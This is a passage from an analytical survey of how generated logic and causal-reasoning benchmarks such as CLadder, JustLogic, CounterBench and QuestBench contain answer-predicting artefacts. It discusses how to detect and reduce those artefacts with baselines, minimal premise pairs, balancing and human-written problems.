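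*Pattern-Based Constraint Satisfaction and Logic Puzzles* (2013) takes the opposite view, that uniqueness is an assumption about whoever supplied the puzzle and that relying on it can lead to the false conclusion that a puzzle has only one solution. For example, without clue 6, the three-house puzzle has three solutions, two of which have the cook in house 1 and differ only in who gardens and who takes photographs. The argument above would rule out both, and the reader would wrongly conclude that the remaining grid is the only solution.

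A model that assumed each puzzle has exactly one solution would get full credit on ZebraLogic, because the solver has made sure that this is true. It could go wrong on a real timetable, where several arrangements may be acceptable and nobody has checked how many there are.

### Clues from a minimal premise set

Every premise in JustLogic's "true" questions is needed for the proof. Suppose the premises are "a", "if a then b" and "if b then c". Both b and c follow, but b needs only the first two premises, so a reader who knows that every premise is needed can tell before seeing the question that it is about c. The reader can also check a finished proof for unused premises, and keep working if there are any. This doesn't work for contracts and news reports, because much of what they contain is irrelevant to any one question.

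Adding distractors removes this clue but can introduce another. If no rule connects Sawyer with Alice, the poet in ProverGen's distractors, a reader can discard every sentence about Alice by the name alone. Distractors about Sawyer are harder to dismiss because the reader has to work out whether they can complete a proof.

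## Can a model learn the generator instead of the reasoning?

A generator can produce a question that nobody has seen before, but its templates, its way of choosing numbers and its formula for the answer stay the same. If some of its earlier questions are on the web, a model can learn from them how the answers usually turn out and apply this to new questions, without having to memorise any of the earlier ones.

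Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that models have learned CLadder, a popular generator of questions about cause and effect, instead of the reasoning it is meant to test. Their study shows convincingly that CLadder's answers are easy to predict, but the evidence that current models get their scores by exploiting this is much weaker.

### How CLadder makes its questions

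Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023. To write each question, a program picks a causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect), a type of question and some probabilities. Templates turn these into a short story that ends in a yes-or-no question, and formulas from the theory of causation give the stored answer. The ten types of question cover association, such as whether two things tend to occur together; intervention, meaning what would happen if somebody changed something; and what would have happened if the past had been different.

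An invented example shows why association and intervention need different methods. Half of a group of patients are severely ill and half mildly ill:

| | Share who take the drug | Recover with it | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Mildly ill | 20% | 90% | 80% |

If everyone took the drug, 70% would recover, and if nobody did, 55% would. But because sicker people are more likely to take it, only 58% of those who take it recover, compared with 70% of those who don't. A reader who knows only these two recovery rates can't tell whether the drug helps without knowing the causal graph. If nothing influenced both who takes the drug and who recovers, the same rates would mean that it does harm.

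### What a random forest can predict

Clarke and colleagues used the public code to generate 9,866 new questions. Many ask about an average treatment effect, that is, whether an action would raise or lower the chance of an outcome. They found they could predict nearly all of these answers by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". Some of the questions contain as many as seven probabilities, but the rule uses only the first two.

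The code contains other regularities. In the public set's easy questions, causes in the 37 stories with real words have effects in consistent directions, so the story is often enough to predict the answer. The hard questions reverse these directions, which is just as predictable. Collider bias questions describe two causes of the same event and ask whether one affects the other. The answer is always "no", or "yes" if the question asks whether one does *not* affect the other. The program prints a correlation in these questions but never uses it.

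The collider answers are logically sound, since two things that share only an effect don't influence each other. But every question of this type tests that same fact, so a model can do as well by following a rule about the wording as by understanding the fact.

The researchers then trained random forests, classifiers that combine many simple decision trees, to predict the answers. One forest used features that they chose by hand, such as the length of the question, certain words and some of the probabilities. Another used the probabilities and a numerical summary of the text from BERT. These are some of the results, with those of a recent OpenAI model for comparison:

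| Question type | Forest, chosen features | Forest, BERT | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten types | 86.8% | 76.2% | 84.4% | 93.5% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 83.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Marginal probability | 93.8% | 62.7% | 90.2% | 98.8% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 97.9% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 51.7% | 72.2% | 93.4% |

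Some of the features that Clarke and colleagues call superficial are close to the intended calculation. A marginal question asks how likely an outcome is overall. Suppose a share p₁ of people smoke, and the outcome has probability p₂ for non-smokers and p₃ for smokers. Its overall probability is then p₂ + p₁p₃ − p₁p₂. If the text gives the three numbers in this order, each term is one of the forest's features, because the researchers included the products of the first, second and last probabilities. The forest that worked from the plain probabilities scored only 62.7% on these questions. The 87% is therefore a fair baseline for a simple model with well-chosen features, but not all of it comes from shortcuts.

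### A few thousand examples are enough

The researchers also trained four open language models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to answer CLadder's public questions without writing out any reasoning. Before training, the models scored between 52.1% and 63.9% on the new questions. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 training examples and above 94% after 16,000. They improved at about the same rate despite their different sizes, which Clarke and colleagues consider consistent with learning superficial features.

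For three of the ten types, however, the generator can produce fewer than 1,200 different questions each, and the researchers included every one. These make up 1,466 of the 9,866 new test questions, or 15%, and many probably also appear among the nearly 42,000 in the public set. This overlap can't explain gains of 30 points or more, so the models must have learned something that also works on unseen questions.

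### Needed for the answer or needed for the label

Clarke and colleagues tested whether models reason about causes by removing information that such reasoning needs. They first deleted the opening statement, which sets out the background and the causal graph, from each question. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers then deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them, scores fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models are unlikely to be using formal causal reasoning, because a model that did would have dropped to chance.

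This conclusion doesn't follow, because a premise can be needed in two ways. It is *logically needed* if the answer no longer follows without it. It is *needed to predict the label* if leaving it out makes the stored answer harder to guess. The graph is logically needed in the drug example, but if the generator produced such reversals in only 2% of its questions, a reader who ignored the graph would lose about two percentage points of accuracy.

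In some questions, the opening statement isn't logically needed. Marginal and correlation questions can be answered from the probabilities alone. Deterministic counterfactuals give rules that always hold, and these usually repeat the information in the graph. For example, one CLadder question first states that a candle affects the room and then gives the rule for when the room is dark. These three types make up about a third of the test questions.

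A reader can also do better than chance when one probability is missing. Suppose a question asks which of two probabilities is larger, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the reader sees only one of them, and it is 0.9, guessing that it is the larger one will be right 90% of the time. A perfect reasoner would guess "larger" when the visible probability is above 0.5 and "smaller" when it is below, and would be right 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Even when a story about everyday life gives no numbers, common sense can help.

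Removing single tokens from marginal questions gives better evidence of fragility. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 on each version 100 times. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy on one question from 100% to about 0%. On a nearly identical question, removing any of several tokens raised its accuracy from 8% to almost 100%. A sound method would not depend on such details. But GPT-5.2 scores 74.9% on marginal questions without reasoning and 99.1% with it, so the fragility may apply mainly to answers it gives without reasoning.

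### Have the models seen CLadder?

Nobody has shown directly that the leading models trained on CLadder data. Clarke and colleagues point out that people have copied the data into many public repositories, that newer models score higher, and that another research team saw o4-mini produce CLadder-style text unprompted. This makes exposure plausible, but newer models would also score higher if they had become better at probability.

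Several of the study's results fit poorly with the idea that exposure explains the scores. GPT-4-0613, an OpenAI model that predates CLadder's publication, scored 98.5% on average treatment effects, so a model can compare two probabilities without having seen CLadder. A model that had learned the generator's patterns should have learned the one in collider questions, which is the simplest of all, yet GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got only 69.7% of these questions right, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning only 58.6%. On deterministic counterfactuals, the forests did no better than guessing, while GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored 93.4%.

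The fine-tuning experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because the model went through thousands of CLadder questions five times and learned only the answers. A few copies of the questions scattered through a vast training set might have a much smaller effect.

### Why an earlier check missed the patterns

Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study as placing CLadder among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts. In that study, *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the answers to 19 benchmarks from simple features of the text. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. For nine of the benchmarks, they found at least a small but detectable agreement between the predictions and the correct answers.

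The two studies are compatible because they tested for different cues. Pacchiardi and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature. Their features were single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and measures of readability and vocabulary. This classifier can learn that "43%" is more common in questions with the answer "yes", but it has no feature for whether the first probability is larger than the second. It also can't easily learn that the same comparison means "yes" after "increase" and "no" after "decrease". A random forest with the right features can compare the probabilities and learn how the answer depends on which word is used.

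Changing the vocabulary doesn't remove patterns like these, because a rule that compares two numbers also works with nonsense words. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 5.34 points lower on CLadder questions with nonsense words than on those that fit common sense, which suggests that familiar stories helped a little.

### The puzzle of CounterBench

If models have learned to reason about causes, they should also do well on similar questions from another generator. Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench, a set of 1,200 questions introduced by Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*. All of them are about hypothetical changes to a chain of events with invented names, and half have the answer "yes". In one example:

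- Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk.
- Plog occurs when Druk doesn't, and it brings about Skrim.
- Either Skrim or Druk is enough for Zimb, which leads to Yurd and then to Wrox.

The question is whether Wrox would occur without Nuv and Splee. Without Nuv, Druk does not occur, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox, and the answer is "yes".

The OpenAI models that Clarke and colleagues tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. They take this as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't generalise. But they asked for one-word answers, and CounterBench scores depend heavily on the prompt. In tests by Chen, Singh and colleagues, some models gave the same answer to every question of a type, which guarantees a score of 50%. GPT-4o could clearly do most of the reasoning, but not with a plain prompt. Its score rose from 52.8% with a plain prompt to 75.8% with one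 that asked for a causal analysis in steps, and to 89.4% with a more detailed procedure that included checking the result.

This doesn't fully explain the newer models' results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 52.1% with reasoning on, although it solved 93.4% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which are the same kind of question. Faulty stored answers are probably not the cause, because two doctoral students got 97.75% right on a sample of 200. A problem with the prompt or the scorer seems more likely than an inability to reason. Counting how often the model answered "yes" and "no" would be an easy first check.

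The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, far above every leading model tested. Clarke and colleagues describe this as transfer, but it isn't clear which questions the forest was trained on. If it was trained only on CLadder, the result is odd, because it scored 48.6% on CLadder's own deterministic counterfactuals. If it was trained on CounterBench, CounterBench has its own cues, possibly including the word "not". When no rule contains "not", removing a cause can never make an event happen, so "yes" should be more common among questions whose rules contain it.

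The open models trained on 4,000 CLadder questions also improved on CounterBench, from about 50% to between 59.2% and 71.5%, so part of what they learned carries over. This also weakens the case that the leading models were exposed to CLadder data. If they had learned the same things from it, they should have shown some of this improvement, but they showed none.

### Earlier tests with changed questions

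Researchers have long changed the details of known questions to test whether a model is reasoning or relying on familiarity. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, into templates. People marked which names and numbers could vary and added conditions, such as requiring a division to leave no remainder. A program then made 50 versions of each question.

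Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the original questions had leaked into the training data, and that models imitate reasoning steps they have seen instead of reasoning logically. However, the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

GSM-Symbolic also stresses how much scores varied between its 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Chance alone could produce a gap that large. Each set has 100 questions, so a model that gets 80% right on average has a standard error of up to four points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores could easily be 12 points apart.

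The later evidence is mixed. Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) automated the method in *RE-IMAGINE* and found that nearly all their models lost around 10% when only the numbers changed. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) still found lower scores on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K for three small models. But Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger than those in GSM8K, although they were meant to be similar. Some of the drop could therefore come from harder arithmetic rather than unfamiliar questions.

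In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) had more control because they trained the models themselves. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, about truth-tellers and liars. Their memorisation score multiplies a model's accuracy by the share of the puzzles it solved that it fails once they are slightly changed. A model that solves 90% of the puzzles but fails 40% of those after the change scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

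After training, models solved nearly all the puzzles they had seen but struggled with slightly altered versions, a clear sign of memorisation. The same training made them better at puzzles they hadn't seen, including easier and harder ones. The models memorised examples and learned to solve puzzles at the same time, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

### When the test is also the training data

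SynLogic and Reasoning Gym are meant for training, whereas with CLadder researchers have to guess whether a model has seen the generator's output. A model trained on one of these collections may do well on fresh questions from it, but it has an advantage over models that weren't, so comparing them is fair only if readers know which generators each model trained on. Reasoning Gym also includes zebra puzzles, so a model can train for ZebraLogic without seeing any of its text. It may gain real skill at eliminating possibilities this way, but only in one type of puzzle.

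Chen, Chen and Lu show how large the advantage can be in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026). They copied the method behind CaLM, another benchmark with generated causal questions, to make 3,500 training questions. After a short round of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on CaLM rose from 27.2% to 93.5%. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, scored 55.4% without this training.

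When the researchers removed the instruction that names the quantity to calculate, models trained by reinforcement learning lost 3.2 points on average, while the model trained to imitate worked solutions lost 30.7. In another test, they removed necessary information and told the models to say when a question couldn't be answered. The best model was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 51.9% before reinforcement learning. This is a better test than forcing a yes-or-no answer, because a model can get credit for noticing that information is missing.

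However, all of these tests are altered versions of CaLM's questions, so they share its conventions, one of which looks wrong. In the training example printed in the paper, when traffic congestion is low, the chance that "appearance" is high is 0.4358, and when congestion is high, it is 0.0511. The question is whether high congestion would have made a high appearance more likely. The answer should be "no", but the stored answer is "yes" because the formula subtracts the probabilities in the wrong order for this question. If other questions of this type have the same fault, training would teach a model to reproduce it, and a model that reasoned correctly would lose marks. On this type of question, o3 scored 30% and the trained model scored 90%.

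A model's performance on problems from outside the generator gives a better idea of what it has learned. The same 14-billion-parameter model averaged 72.7% on three maths benchmarks before the training and 72.9% afterwards, so its large gain on CaLM brought no general improvement in maths.

Broader collections can help more. Sileo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on ordinary text and instructions, and replaced 20% of the training data with generated questions. On DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, the model's score rose from 33.1 to 41.7 with their own collection and to 39.2 with Reasoning Gym, but fell to 32.5 with SynLogic. On algorithmic reasoning tasks, their collection raised the score from 43.6% to 45.3%, while Reasoning Gym lowered it to 40.7% and SynLogic to 41.6%. The comparison favours their collection because they designed it for this kind of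 training, while the other two are mainly for reinforcement learning. Still, Reasoning Gym helped on one test and hurt on the other, which testing the model only on Reasoning Gym's own questions could not have shown.

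## How can artefacts be detected and reduced?

CLadder had been public for about three years when Clarke and colleagues showed that comparing two numbers answers nearly every question of one type. Its developers could have found this before release, because a generator can produce enough data to search for patterns and the simplest tests take almost no effort to run.

### Tests in order of cost

The first four tests in this table don't need a language model:

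| Test | Score if there is no artefact | What a different score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | 33.3% with three balanced answers | the answers are unbalanced |
| Train a classifier on the questions without their premises | same as above | the wording of the question gives away the answer |
| Train a bag-of-words classifier, which sees only which words occur, on questions and premises | same as above | some words go with one answer |
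| Train a small classifier on counts, numbers, word overlap and word order | close to the above | the structure of the text gives away the answer |
| Shuffle the premises and retest the language model | unchanged | the model relies on the order of the premises |
| Give each question the premises of another and retest the language model | the share of questions whose original answer is "uncertain" | the model answers from the question alone |

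With 1,000 questions and three equally common answers, guessing usually scores between 30% and 36%. A classifier that scores 40% has almost certainly learned a pattern that predicts the answers. JustLogic's statement-only classifier scored 63.2%.

A bag-of-words classifier can't compare two numbers, so only the fourth test would have caught CLadder's pattern. Developers can train that classifier on tens of thousands of new questions, but they must keep repeats out of the test set, which is difficult when a generator has few distinct questions. A high score doesn't always indicate an artefact, because computing some features is part of the intended reasoning. Clarke and colleagues suggest using such a classifier's score as a baseline that a language model must beat before its result is surprising.

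Shuffling the premises makes no logical difference in a grid puzzle or an entailment question, though it does in a story where people move around. If a model's score drops after shuffling, the cause could be the generator or the model. If the generator always prints premises in the order of the proof, the model may have come to depend on that order. But Vompa and Tammet note that models that read strictly from left to right, as most language models do, are sensitive to premise order anyway. When they let a small model see the whole problem at once, its direct answers to questions of up to six steps improved by roughly eight points, with a wide margin of error. Developers can avoid the problem by shuffling the premises of every question before release.

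In the last test, the scorer keeps the original answers. A model that reasons correctly will now answer "uncertain" almost every time, which matches the original answer for 34.9% of JustLogic's test questions. A model that scored 50% would have to be getting information from the statement itself. A solver should check each new combination of premises and statement, since the borrowed premises could happen to settle the question. This test can't detect reliance on word overlap.

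Sileo and colleagues publish a checklist of eight questions for developers of generators. Four of them are about training, such as whether a model can learn anything at the chosen difficulty. The other four apply to any benchmark:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Do the prompt, stored answer and scorer agree? | strong models consistently disagree with the stored answer, and a person confirms the error | fix the code and add a regression test |
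| Is there only one answer, or a standard way to write it? | several correct answers, ties, or different ways to write the same answer | add a tie-breaking rule or compare meanings |
| Are the answers varied and free of shortcuts? | one answer dominates, or a baseline using only answer frequencies, words, length or formatting scores well above chance | rebalance the answers, remove the cue or drop the variant |
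| Does the scorer reject wrong replies? | nonsense, malformed replies or slightly altered answers get credit | test the scorer on correct, wrong, malformed and adversarial replies |

The baselines in the third row resemble the first three tests above, so they could miss a pattern like CLadder's. Reasoning Core's automatic checks don't test for shortcuts, as Sileo and colleagues point out, so somebody has to run the baselines separately for each generator.

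### Removing one premise

Minimal premise sets make a more demanding test possible, because removing one premise changes the answer but very little of the text.

Suppose the question about the three-house puzzle is what Arnold drinks. With all six clues, the answer is water, because clue 5 says so. Without clue 5, the other clues still determine where everyone lives and that Eric drinks the milk, but not who gets the tea and who gets the water:

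| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | Peter, tea | Arnold, water | Eric, milk |
| Second solution | Peter, water | Arnold, tea | Eric, milk |

The correct answer is now that the clues don't settle the question. A classifier that sees only the question must give the same answer to both versions, so it gets exactly one right. If credit is given only when both answers are right, the classifier scores zero.

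This pair still has two weaknesses. The complete version has six clues and the other has five, so a model could learn to answer "undetermined" whenever there are five clues. The complete version can also be solved without reasoning, because one clue states the answer.

A better question is which drink is in house 2. The answer, water, depends on clues 1, 4, 5 and 6 but not on clues 2 and 3. One version of the puzzle can omit clue 1, "Arnold is not in house 1", and the other can omit clue 3, "The photographer is not in house 1". Both versions have five clues, and the missing sentences have the same form. The answer is still water without clue 3, but without clue 1 Arnold could live in house 1 with his water, which would put the tea in house 2. The only reliable way to tell the versions apart is to work out what follows from the clues.

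TreeCut applies the same idea to arithmetic. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes it as generating each problem from a tree of quantities and the relations between them. Only one path leads to the answer, so removing any link on it makes the problem unanswerable. This is harder to do with published puzzles, because nobody has recorded which sentences the answer depends on.

Pairs can also show what a model learned in training. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained a model on a payphone problem that omits the initial rate, and the model became better at declining other unanswerable questions. The improvement disappeared when the training problem included the missing sentence but was otherwise the same, so the problem's topic and wording can't explain the improvement.

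Small models often handle such changes badly. *DeltaLogic* (2026) makes a minimal edit to the premises after a model answers, and asks again. Some models kept their old answer, and others switched to "uncertain". A third group mostly revised correctly but sometimes changed an answer that should have stayed the same.

Familiar puzzles are another source of artefacts. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes a puzzle about a family whose members each like a different colour. The model gave a full solution even though the researchers had removed most of the clues. It may have recognised the original puzzle and filled in the missing clues from memory. A generator can largely avoid this by making a new puzzle for each pair.

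### Asking for the missing fact

A model that answers "uncertain" may not know what information is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that lack one fact needed to solve them. The model must choose, from a list, a question whose answer would make the problem solvable.

Their logic problems use the rules about Alice from SimpleLogic. Here is an invented example:

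- Alice is kind and smart.
- If Alice is calm and kind, she is happy.
- If Alice is happy and smart, she is calm.

To find out whether Alice is happy, we need to ask whether she is calm. If she is, the first rule makes her happy. If she isn't, she can't be happy, because under the second rule being happy would make her calm.

To make such problems, the program works backwards from the target and lists every set of facts that would make it true and every set that would make it false. It looks for one set of each kind that differ in the value of just one fact, and removes that fact from both. Then it checks that the remaining facts don't already determine whether the target is true. A problem can have more than one correct question, and the scorer accepts any of them.

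The planning problems involve stacking blocks when part of the starting position is unknown, and some of them need no question. The maths problems are school exercises from which people removed one necessary number. These are the scores without worked examples:

| Model or method | Logic | Planning | Maths in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 84.7% |
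| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 86.8% |
| Breadth-first search, depth 5 | 80.6% | 27.2% | 100% |
| Breadth-first search, depth 10 | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% |

The experiments ended in March 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The maths problems are also much smaller, averaging 3.5 variables compared with 37.9 in the logic problems.

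Li and colleagues conclude that being able to solve a problem may not be enough to identify what is missing from it. This may be right, but their comparison on logic problems hardly tests it. They kept only the problems for which a model had solved at least one complete version, and the scores barely changed. However, this filter removed almost no problems. It kept all 1,150 for Gemini and at least 1,088 for every other model, including one with only 2 billion parameters. A model can easily pass the filter by guessing, because the complete versions are true-or-false questions and a problem can have several of them.

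In another experiment, the researchers mixed complete and incomplete problems and let the models answer "not sure". In planning, 41.8% of the problems were incomplete, but GPT-4o answered "not sure" only 0.7% of the time, Gemini 1.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.6%. A benchmark with only solvable problems would not reveal how rarely the models give this answer when a problem is incomplete.

### Recognising puzzles that have no solution

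A problem can also be unanswerable because its conditions contradict each other. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, built a test set of 458 solvable and 441 unsolvable problems. Most are puzzles: making 24 from a set of numbers, finding a route through a graph that visits every point once, shading cells in a number grid, and escaping a maze. A solver or an exhaustive search confirms which puzzles are impossible.

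The mazes make good pairs because the program makes a maze impossible by adding a single obstacle at a point that every route passes through. For the graphs, the program may remove connections or split the graph into separate parts, which could make impossible graphs recognisable because they have fewer connections. A small classifier could test for this.

The remaining problems come from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A language model inserted contradictions into them, and people checked the final test set. These are the results, averaged over the types of problem:

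| Model | Solvable problems solved | Unsolvable problems recognised | Unsolvable AIME problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 97.4% | 84.1% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 88.4% | 84.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 45.9% | 66.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.4% | 38.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 69.4% | 87.5% | 40.4% |

Gemini 3 recognised 94.6% of the impossible puzzles but only about a fifth of the contradictory AIME competition problems. Faulty labels could explain some of this gap, because no solver checked the AIME problems. But a contradiction hidden in a long calculation is also probably much harder to notice than a blocked maze.

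The last row shows the effect of reinforcement learning. The model earned one point for a correct solution or for recognising an impossible problem, got nothing for a wrong solution, and lost half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. Without the penalty, a model that can't solve a puzzle would lose nothing by declaring it impossible. Since the training and test puzzles come from the same generators, the model may also have learned some of the generators' cues.

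Success rates on possible and impossible mazes have to appear together. Before training, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B recognised 85.6% of the impossible easy mazes but solved none of the possible ones. It probably called nearly every maze unsolvable, so the first figure alone would overstate its ability.

### Balancing the data

Once developers have found a cue, they can discard questions until it no longer predicts the answer, but this gets harder when several cues jointly predict the answer. Vompa and Tammet instead alter each question so that its answer changes while its surface statistics stay nearly the same.

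If the queried adjective in a SimpleLogic question is provable, the program removes facts or rules until it is no longer provable. It replaces each one with something similar, such as another rule that concludes the same adjective but has premises that are harder to prove. If the adjective isn't provable, the program adds one rule that completes a proof and removes an existing rule with the same conclusion.

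The correlations between three features and the answer changed as follows:

| Feature | Original questions | Altered questions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Occurrences of the queried adjective | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | −0.131 | −0.021 |

In the combined set, all three cues are close to useless because the altered questions have opposite cues that cancel out those in the original questions. But a model that could tell altered questions from original ones could still use both sets of cues. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that models may find more complex patterns that these correlations don't measure.

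They trained small models on Rule-Priority questions and tested them on Label-Priority questions. When the training included written-out proofs, adding the altered questions raised the accuracy of direct answers by 7 to 9 points. Without the proofs, adding them made no clear difference on questions of up to six steps. Balancing therefore seems to help a model learn the logic, but doesn't guarantee it.

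### Better questions and more varied wording

Chen and colleagues could remove JustLogic's overlap cue by taking the statements for "uncertain" questions from the premises. For example, the earlier premises about relics, dogs and fertilizers do not establish whether relics are artifacts. Two solver searches would confirm the "uncertain" label.

Some arguments don't contain a statement that the premises leave unsettled. For example, if the premises are "a", "if a then b" and "if b then c", then a, b and c are all true. The program would have to remove a premise or add a distractor to create one. A new cue can also appear, because conclusions tend to follow "then" while unsettled statements tend to follow "if" or "either", and a classifier could learn the difference. Developers should therefore rerun the baselines after every change.

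Varied wording helps only if the program chooses it independently of the answer. JustLogic's program, for example, could put every statement into a template, which would stop template use from revealing "uncertain" answers without adding any templates. More templates also mean more sentences to check for mistakes, and they don't affect patterns in the numbers or the structure.

### Private questions and independent generators

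Keeping a generator private stops its questions and code from reaching training data through the web. The artefacts remain, but models have less opportunity to learn them. However, outsiders can't check the code, and many of the defects that Sileo and colleagues found in other collections would have been hard to find without access to the code. Secrecy is also easy to lose, because a few thousand leaked questions can be enough to teach a model the patterns, as with CLadder. When a private test is run on a model through an online service, the model's developer may be able to keep the questions.

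It takes fewer resources to publish most of a test and hold back the rest. LLMEval, a Chinese evaluation project, holds back 50 of the 246 easier problems and 36 of the 190 harder ones in its logic benchmark. It uses them for its official ranking and to check whether models have seen the public problems. With so few private problems, only a large gap between public and private scores would be convincing. A model that scores about 37% on the harder problems could easily show a gap of up to 18 points by chance.

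Testing on another generator is more informative, because a shortcut that works on one may fail on the other. The second generator should have different developers. The Rule-Priority and Label-Priority generators, for example, come from the same researchers and share a vocabulary, a sentence format and the closed-world convention. A model could do well on both by learning these shared features.

A low score is harder to interpret when the problems come from a truly independent generator. The model may have relied on shortcuts, or it may have misunderstood a new convention or answer format. Giving it a few worked examples and explaining the conventions would help separate these causes.

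### Writing the story first

Benchmark designers can also avoid templates by having people write problems first and then translating them into formulas. *LLMEval-Logic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) started with 521 Chinese problems about everyday situations such as schedules and eligibility rules. People with some training in logic wrote the problems, specialists reviewed the text and formulas, and Z3 checked that the stored answers follow from the formulas.

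One problem asks which instruments to add to a piece of music. One of its rules is "If the horn is added, the tuba must be added". Under another, the piece gets an alto horn exactly when it has a trumpet but no horn. The setting is realistic, but these rules read much like formulas, so writing first doesn't necessarily produce natural prose.

The benchmark has 246 basic problems with one question each and 190 harder problems with about five questions each. Language models created the harder problems by rewriting problems that had been too easy, adding branches, distractors and hypothetical changes. A model gets credit for a harder problem only if it answers all of its questions correctly.

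| Model | Basic problems | Hard problems | Individual questions in hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 37.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 36.7% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 71.8% | 32.6% | 68.4% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 75.5% | 20.4% | 63.3% |

The all-or-nothing rule explains much of the drop. If a model answers each question correctly 76% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five right only about 25% of the time. A hard problem can still contain cues, so the low scores are limited evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim that their problems resist shortcuts. A classifier that sees only the questions would test this more directly.

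They also asked models to translate the basic problems into formulas. GPT-5.4 Pro's formulas led to the right answer for 66.3% of the problems, but only 30.1% also met every requirement on a list written by experts. Wrong formulas can produce the right answer, especially when there are few possible answers.

### When two translations agree

A later revision of the benchmark, HyperLogic, adds a second translation. Two AI agents independently turn each problem into constraints and queries, and solvers derive the answers. A human expert then reviews both versions, with these results for the audited questions:

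| Outcome | The two answers agreed | The two answers disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Both translations were correct | 58.7% | – |
| One translation needed correction | – | 81.1% |
| Both translations needed correction | 27.0% | 5.3% |
| The answers differed only in notation | – | 9.5% |
| The original text was ambiguous | 14.3% | 4.2% |

Matching answers don't reliably show that the translations are correct. In more than a quarter of the cases where the answers matched, both translations needed correction. Disagreement is a useful sign of a problem, because it nearly always came from a real error or an ambiguous text.

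The table doesn't show how often the translations disagreed, because each column adds up to 100%. The percentages would fit 63 questions with agreement and 95 with disagreement, which would mean 60% disagreed. Larger totals would fit too, so this is only a rough guess.

HyperLogic also has a good way to look for missing and invented rules. To find missing rules, a program picks situations that the formulas allow and describes them in words. A checker then looks for a sentence in the story that forbids them. In the house puzzle, this could reveal the missing footnote to clue 4. To find invented rules, the program deletes one constraint at a time and describes a situation that only that constraint ruled out. If the story allows that situation, the constraint was too strict.

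Zhang and colleagues tested seven models as agents that could write and run code. In the hardest questions, the agents had to find a set of contradictory rules in which every rule is needed for the contradiction. They got 15.3% right, with or without a special library for modelling the problem. The score might be low partly because the scorer compares replies with a reference answer and may reject other correct sets.

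Writing the story first greatly limits scale and control. A few hundred problems required trained authors, specialist reviewers and several rounds of checks, whereas JustLogic's program can produce thousands of questions without further work. Designers also can't set exactly how many reasoning steps each story needs, and if the problems leak, people have to write new ones. Story-first benchmarks are probably most useful alongside generated ones. If a model does much better on the generated questions than other models with similar scores on the human-written ones, it may have learned the generator's patterns.
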